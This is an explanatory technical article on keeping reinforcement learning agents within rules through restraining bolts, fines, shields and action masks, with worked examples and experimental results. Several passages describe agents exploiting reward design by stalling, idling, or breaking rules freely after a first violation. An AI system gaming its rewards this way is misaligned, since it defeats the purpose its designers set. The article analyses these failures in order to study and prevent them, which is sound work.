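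More guests also raise the threshold. Suppose ten guests arrive one after another, and the bolt still gives a single reward at the end. Once the robot has broken the rule, it can serve beer to everyone else without losing any more reward. If it breaks the rule with the first guest, it loses $r$ but gains an extra 0.2 from each of the other nine. To make it serve soft drinks throughout, $r$ must satisfy $0.1(r-1.8)>0.2$, or $r>3.8$.

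If an authority sets a very large reward to be safe, the robot may stop serving altogether. With $r=2{,}000$, a one in a thousand chance that a soft drink contains alcohol and reaches a minor lowers the robot's expected reward by 2, more than the 0.8 it gets for serving the drink.

### Checking a trained policy

These calculations use the probability that a guest is a minor, which neither the bolt nor the agent has. De Giacomo and colleagues write that formally checking whether a trained policy keeps the rules first requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents. At the party, the model would have to cover where each guest sits, how old they are, and how each delivery changes what they have received.

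With such a model, one can use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. In the usual procedure, described in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the user writes the model in a language such as PRISM, states the property formally, and gives both to a checker such as Storm. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next in the model. For the one-guest party, the checker would calculate that the robot reaches "broken" with probability 0.1 if it serves beer and 0 if it serves soft drinks.

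The checker's result is reliable only if the model is accurate. If twice as many real guests are minors as the model assumes, the beer policy breaks the rule twice as often as the checker calculated. Writing the model is also work that the bolt was meant to avoid. Without a model, one can only test the policy. A thousand independent evenings without a violation would justify 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%, provided the test evenings resemble the real ones.

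### Paying at every step rewards idling

The examples so far assume a single payment at the end, not the payment at every step that the 2019 definition literally prescribes. With payment at every step and a discount factor of 0.999, a robot that never breaks the rule and never finishes receives up to

$$r\,(1+0.999+0.999^2+\dots)=\frac{r}{1-0.999}=1{,}000\,r.$$

Suppose the evening ends as soon as the robot serves its one guest. If $r$ exceeds about 0.0008, the robot does better to wait than to serve the soft drink. But $r$ has to exceed 2 to make the soft drink better than beer, so no value of $r$ makes the robot serve a soft drink promptly.

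Neufeld and colleagues analyzed a similar case in 2024, in which a simulated merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant receives a reward of 50 for each item collected and 100 for each item sold, and the bolt adds $r$ for each step in which the merchant obeys a ban on taking wood. The merchant can also stall in a dangerous area by making up to 15 hopeless attempts to escape from bandits. With a discount factor of 0.9, they calculate that $r$ must be above 103.1 for the merchant to leave the wood alone, but below 60.0 to prevent stalling.

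The first of these figures assumes that the merchant loses only one payment by taking wood. Under an "always" rule it would lose all later payments too, which lowers the threshold to about 22. But stalling for a while and then finishing the job becomes worthwhile once $r$ exceeds about 21.6, so still no reward works, though the margin is much smaller.

### Fines instead of rewards

Giving the reward only when the episode is *Done* removes the incentive to stall, but the agent still has no reason to avoid further violations after its first. The 2024 paper solves both problems with normative restraining bolts, which penalize the agent for violations and give no reward for compliance, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. The host's rule becomes $\Diamond(\textit{alcohol}\wedge\textit{minor})$, "at some point a minor gets alcohol", with a negative reward. The automaton resets after each penalty,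 so the next violation brings another. At the party, each beer now carries an expected penalty of a tenth of the full amount, so any penalty above 2 is enough however many guests there are.

Separate fines can also express rules about what to do after breaking another rule. In one experiment, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it there, it had to hand over its goods. Neufeld and colleagues set the fines at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods. The only route to the market passed through one dangerous area. The merchant entered it and gave up its goods, then avoided a second dangerous area even though that meant collecting fewer resources. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because it had already been fined for the first. The method also handles exceptions by returning the fine when the agent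 has permission.

Neufeld and colleagues still had to set the size of these fines by trial and error. Fines can also make inaction attractive. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the merchant circled near home until time ran out when the ban on dangerous areas was its only rule and nothing forced it to move on.

### Calculating the fines from a ranking

That 2025 paper replaces trial and error with ordered normative restraining bolts. The authority ranks the rules, and an algorithm calculates the fines. It treats each rule as a separate objective, the expected discounted number of violations:

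$$C_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the agent breaks rule } i \text{ at step } t]\Bigr].$$

The aim is a policy that minimises $C_1$ for the highest-ranked rule, then minimises $C_2$ among the policies that are best for the first rule, and so on, with the agent's own task last. To set the fines, the algorithm computes the policies that are optimal for some combination of positive fines and picks the one that fits the ranking. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest fines that make this policy better than all the others.

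The main theorems show that if every state offers an action that is optimal for all the rules at once, some policy minimises $C_i$ for every rule simultaneously. They also show that if the rules conflict, some policy still follows the ranking, and every policy that is optimal under the calculated fines does so.

In the merchant example, the first priority is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid dangerous areas. The algorithm sets the fines at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crosses the one dangerous area on its way to the market and avoids the other. The lower-ranked rule has the higher fine, so the size of a fine doesn't show how important the rule is. This is presumably because the merchant already earns money at the market, whereas the second dangerous area lies on a richer route. For the bandit rules,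 the algorithm sets fines of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-picked fines of 5 and 120.

Calculating the fines for two rules on the market example's small map took about 2.5 hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each rule's automaton multiplies the number of states. The calculation is a form of value iteration, so it needs the environment's transition probabilities, although the agent itself can learn without them.

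### What "minimises violations" means

By the theorem, no other policy has a lower expected discounted number of violations or, when rules conflict, does better on the rules taken in ranked order. The minimum can be above zero, as it is for the merchant, who can't reach the market without entering a dangerous area. It is also an average, so individual episodes can be worse.

Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70 together, so a policy can minimise the discounted count by postponing a violation even if that doubles it. Unlike a constraint with a stated tolerance, the result also sets no limit on how high the minimum may be.

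The theorem also doesn't apply while the agent is still learning. In a plain-language account of the work, AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld say the guarantee depends on the agent learning optimal behaviour. The calculated fines deal with rewards that are too small, and the ranking deals with rules that the agent can't satisfy together, but the agent can still break rules because it is exploring or hasn't finished learning.

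### Larger problems: the Pac-Man experiments

The ordered bolt needs tables of values that would be far too large for most realistic problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) instead trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under normative bolts. The player has to eat 55 food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts that wander at random. After eating one of two power pellets, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The rules either restrict eating ghosts or require it. The networks received 83 features of the game and the states of the rule automata.

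Calculating the fines was infeasible, so Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of fines between 50 and 5,000 for each set of rules and scored the resulting policies on violations and points. For a ban on eating ghosts, they settled on a fine of 1,637, about eight times the points for eating one. They then trained 20 policies for each setting and tested each on 10,000 games. The table gives average violations per game for two standard learning algorithms, DQN (deep Q-networks) and PPO (proximal policy optimization).

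| Rules | Violation counted | No bolt: DQN | No bolt: PPO | Bolt: DQN | Bolt: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | Ghost eaten | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | Orange ghost eaten | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | Deadline missed | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| Meet the deadline, otherwise eat no ghosts | Deadline missed | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.036 |
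| The same | Ghost eaten | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.093 | 1.03 |

For the simple ban on eating ghosts, the bolt removed more than 99.7% of violations. The DQN agent still ate about one ghost in every 110 games, and the PPO agent about one in every 210. DQN's average score fell from about 1,490 to 869, mostly because it gave up the points for eating ghosts. These figures are for trained policies and don't include ghosts the agents ate while learning.

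The last two rows test conflicting rules. The deadline has priority over the ban on eating ghosts, so the ideal player eats exactly one. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in under 4% of games. DQN ate only 0.093 ghosts per game, but it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. It broke neither rule in about half of its games, which is possible only if it never reached 100 points in those games. The score and win rate are therefore needed to distinguish this failure from obedience.

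In another experiment, DQN learned from the automaton states and images of the game. It learned the three conflict-free rule sets, but training failed on the conflicting ones. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the fine for missing the deadline. Even in the image experiments, the rule automata received correct labels for events such as eating a blue ghost. If a system had to recognise these events itself, its mistakes would cause undeserved fines and missed violations.

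The 2026 paper also argues against the strict rankings of the 2025 method. If a strict ranking puts avoiding collisions first for a self-driving car, no benefit to a lower-ranked rule or to the car's task can justify even the smallest increase in collision risk. The car therefore never leaves the garage, because any trip carries some risk and staying parked carries none.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore loosen the ranking when they score policies during the search for fines. Each rule's compliance score, scaled from 0 to 1, counts $b$ times as much as that of a rule one rank below. With their choice of $b=10$, a policy may do slightly worse on a high-ranked rule if it does much better on a lower one. They tested the effect of $b$ on a player that had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 but was allowed to eat only blue ones. With a stricter ranking, the player did slightly better on the deadline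 but ate many more forbidden ghosts. A looser ranking requires somebody to decide how many violations of one rule count as much as one violation of another.

Another limitation is that normative and ordered bolts allow a violation only where the rules provide for it, and rules rarely cover every situation. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, presents a value-based bolt that links each rule to the human values behind it and permits a violation when those values justify it.

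## Shields and action masks: blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a separate component that lets through only those actions after which the agent can still keep the rule. A restraining bolt changes the reward for an action but leaves the action available, so a robot with a bolt can still hand a child a beer, however large the penalty. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea of a shield from earlier work on controllers that respond continually to their surroundings, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

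One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The agent has to learn how the cost of heating depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

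### How to compute a shield

The designer computes the shield before any learning starts:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, as for a bolt. The tank's automaton has to record how long the valve has had its present setting.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a finite-state machine that lists everything that could happen after each action. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres in a second, and with the valve closed it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out heating costs. It may include events that never happen, but it must not omit any that can.
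3. Combine the two machines into a game between the agent and the environment. The environment picks the next observation, then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. It wins automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. Start a list with the losing states. Add every state in which the environment can force a move onto the list regardless of the agent's action, and repeat until there is nothing to add. The states left over are the winning region.
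5. Permit an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, and the tank overflows at 100. From 93 litres, the worst case is 99. The shield also blocks the agent from closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty it.

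Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The replacement can be a fixed safe action or, if the agent ranks several actions, the highest-ranked safe one.

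Preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. Post-posed shields work with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, the designer must decide what reward the agent gets when the shield replaces an unsafe action it chose. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, training doesn't discourage it from choosing the unsafe action again. If it gets a penalty, it may learn to avoid the action, but this isn't guaranteed. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

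In the tank experiment, computing a post-posed shield took less than a second. Q-learning and Sarsa agents all learned an optimal policy with or without the shield, but the shielded agents learned it much faster. In a driving simulation from the same paper, an unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. Shields don't always speed up learning, though. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shielded agent gets no experience of unsafe states, which can help an agent understand its task.

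### What the guarantee depends on

A shield gives a hard guarantee both during and after learning, but only if the abstraction is correct. According to the proof, the agent can break the rule only after the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. For example, if the tank's real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102.

The shield's observations must also be correct. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. In the party example, the shield would permit the beer if its camera system mistook a child for an adult.

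The agent must be able to enforce the rule from its starting state. If the outflow could reach 3 litres per second, no valve setting could guarantee that the tank never runs dry, so the winning region would be empty. The designer would then have to relax the rule or change the tank.

Finally, the rule must say that something never happens. Such a rule can only be broken at a definite time, so there is always a last moment at which the shield can step in. "Every guest eventually gets a drink" has no such moment, because a robot that has served nobody for an hour could still serve everyone later, so the shield would never have a reason to block waiting. A deadline solves this, since "every guest gets a drink within 30 minutes" can be broken at a definite time. Without a deadline, a shield can only keep the goal reachable, for instance by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it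 arrives. Könighofer and colleagues explain that this is enough under extra assumptions, such as that the agent keeps exploring at random and so eventually reaches the goal.

### One formula for each action

De Giacomo helped develop a method that blocks actions without an abstraction or a game. Varricchione and colleagues called it a preemptive restraining bolt in 2023, and Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues gave it its present name in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024). The designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent may take an action only when that action's formula is true of the history so far. The formulas use a temporal logic of the past, with operators for "at the previous step" (⊖), "since", and "at some point in the past".

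At the party, the formula for "serve" is true if the robot is holding a snack and is next to a guest who has not had one. It is also true if the robot is holding a drink and is next to a guest who has not had one, provided the drink is non-alcoholic or the guest is not a minor.

To check past-time formulas, the mask needs to store only one true-or-false value for each part of each formula, not a record of the whole evening. For example, "the guest has had a drink at some point" is true now if the guest is getting a drink now or if the statement was true one step ago. Every past-time formula can be checked this way, using the current step and the values stored from the previous one.

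A mask gives the agent much more information than a bolt does. A bolt sends automaton states and rewards after the agent has acted, whereas a mask provides the list of permitted actions beforehand, and the agent's policy can depend on all the stored values, including the fluents. In the party with one beer and random seating, if the robot is at the left chair with the beer and "serve" is not on its list, the child must be sitting there. The robot can then take the beer to the other chair. It can earn its reward of 1 every evening without a violation, which the bolt's robot couldn't do for any size of $r$. Part of the mask's advantage therefore comes from the information it gives the robot rather than from blocking actions.

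Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent can find the best policy that obeys the mask using only its own state and the stored values. They assume the agent's state and the fluents together determine the probabilities of what comes next. Since the policy can use both, the proof doesn't need the bolt's independence condition.

### Masks compared with shields

A second theorem shows that for every shield computed from a temporal-logic safety rule, some mask permits exactly the same actions after every history. The proof uses a known result that, for any state of the rule's automaton, a past-time formula can describe exactly the histories that lead there. The mask's formula for each action then lists the situations in which the shield would permit that action. However, the mask's fluents must include the current state of the shield's abstraction, so this construction needs the model that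 masks otherwise do without. The theorem also sets no limit on the formulas' length.

Masks take less computation than shields. The time needed to build a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, and the agent then has to learn on a product that can be equally large. A mask whose formulas have $n$ parts adds $n$ true-or-false features to the agent's state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $2^n$. But the mask's designer has to work out the limit of 93 litres by hand, whereas the shield's designer writes "never overflow" and solving the game produces the limit.

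The tank shows how easily this can go wrong. Both the 2023 and the 2024 paper print these formulas:

$$\varphi_{\textit{open}} = \textit{level}\le 93 \,\wedge\, (\textit{close} \rightarrow \ominus\textit{close} \wedge \ominus\ominus\textit{close})$$

$$\varphi_{\textit{close}} = \textit{level}\ge 4 \,\wedge\, (\textit{open} \rightarrow \ominus\textit{open} \wedge \ominus\ominus\textit{open})$$

The agent has only these two actions, and keeping the valve open counts as choosing "open" again. The method assumes that at least one action is always permitted. Suppose the valve has been closed for three seconds, the level is 93, and the agent opens it:

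| Situation | "Open" permitted? | "Close" permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening, level 93 | Yes | Yes |
| One second later, level still 93 | Yes | No, open for only one second |
| One second later, level 94 or 95 | No, level above 93 | No, open for only one second |

In the last case the agent has no permitted action. With levels in whole litres, this can happen after opening the valve at 90 to 93 litres, or after closing it at 4 or 5. The 2023 paper's description in words is better on one point, since it lets an open valve stay open. To match the shield, the limit of 93 should apply only to opening a closed valve. A newly opened valve should be allowed to stay open for its three seconds, and after that for as long as the level is at most 97. The formula for "close" needs similar changes.

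The theorem is unaffected, because the mask in its proof copies the shield exactly. The paper's code repository has its own version of the tank, which may handle an open valve differently, so the software may not share the error in the printed formulas. Varricchione and colleagues leave out their tank results because, they argue, the theorem shows that mask and shield lead to the same policies, but this isn't true of the printed mask.

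### A bolt and a mask at the same party

Varricchione and colleagues also compared a mask with a restraining bolt on a version of Cocktail Party with four guests on a 5×5 grid. Both agents used the learning algorithm and settings of the original bolt experiment. Each agent had 10 training runs of 4,000 episodes, with at most 1,000 steps per episode.

The bolt's agent committed a median of 164.5 violations. If that is the total for a run, it broke the rule about once every 24 episodes. The mask's agent can't break the rule, because the mask removes "serve" whenever serving would break it. This agent also earned a higher median reward and learned all four serving tasks sooner. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions to choose from.

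The violation count covers training, including random exploration, so it is weak evidence of how well a bolt's agent behaves once trained. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of blocking actions from the effect of the mask's extra information. A third agent that had the mask's information but could take any action would have separated the two effects.

### When some risk is unavoidable

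A shield that allows no risk may block almost every action. If a gust of wind could blow a drone into a building from any nearby position, the shield keeps the drone away from buildings altogether. Probabilistic shields instead use a model with probabilities and allow an action if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

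Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. With $\varepsilon=0$, which allowed no risk, the drone took a long detour around a building. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. The drones with these two settings learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with $\varepsilon=0$.

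But the limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can grow with each decision. In an example from the same article, an agent makes four decisions in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

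*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the overall limit is a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to kill the agent. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. It must either block a policy that was within the limit or risk permitting one that isn't.

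Heck and colleagues therefore restrict the agent somewhat in order to limit the total risk. One of their methods builds the shield gradually from recorded histories, adding permitted actions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The resulting shields permit much more than the cautious alternatives, but building them may take many histories and still requires a model with correct probabilities.

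Writing such a model takes work and expertise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that connects shields to standard learning software and generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, the user still has to supply the model. If no action meets the risk limit, the tool permits the least risky ones, even though they exceed the limit.

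### Learning the shield from data

The probabilities can instead be estimated from data, but the estimates can be wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and build a shield that works for the worst case within those ranges. For example, if an action has caused no violation in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval still allows a violation probability of up to 3.6%. After 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.37%. The shield sets a limit on risk for the whole task and keeps the agent's choices within it.

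The ranges contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. If they do, the shield keeps the probability of breaking the rule below the chosen limit during and after learning. In tests on three kinds of environment, with up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the robust shields kept to the limit, while shields based on single estimates often exceeded it when samples were few. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. The method requires samples of what each action does in each state, from earlier runs or a simulator, instead of known probabilities. It also requires some knowledge of which transitions are possible or how rare they can be. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the samples come from an environment that behaves the same way.

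Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, let the agent learn about risk while it learns its task. Their system trains a second, backup policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. When the agent proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk exceeds the allowance for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The allowances for all steps add up to no more than the total limit. The system has three modes:

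| Mode | Where the risk estimate comes from | When the total limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from experience | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Risk learned directly, without a model | Once learning has converged |

All three modes assume that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states, and that any excessive risk would show up within a fixed number of steps $H$. In tests on small environments, the two learning modes met the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger of these environments. These results cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they leave out earlier violations.

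The number of visits required in the model-based mode grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$, where $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than the allowance for one step. If a total limit of 5% is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step's allowance is 0.05%, and with $H=10$ the factor exceeds 400 million. This is a worst-case bound, and practical systems may need far less experience. The theorem requires these visits for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so an agent that learns in the real world would have to try each dangerous action many times before the guarantee against it took effect.
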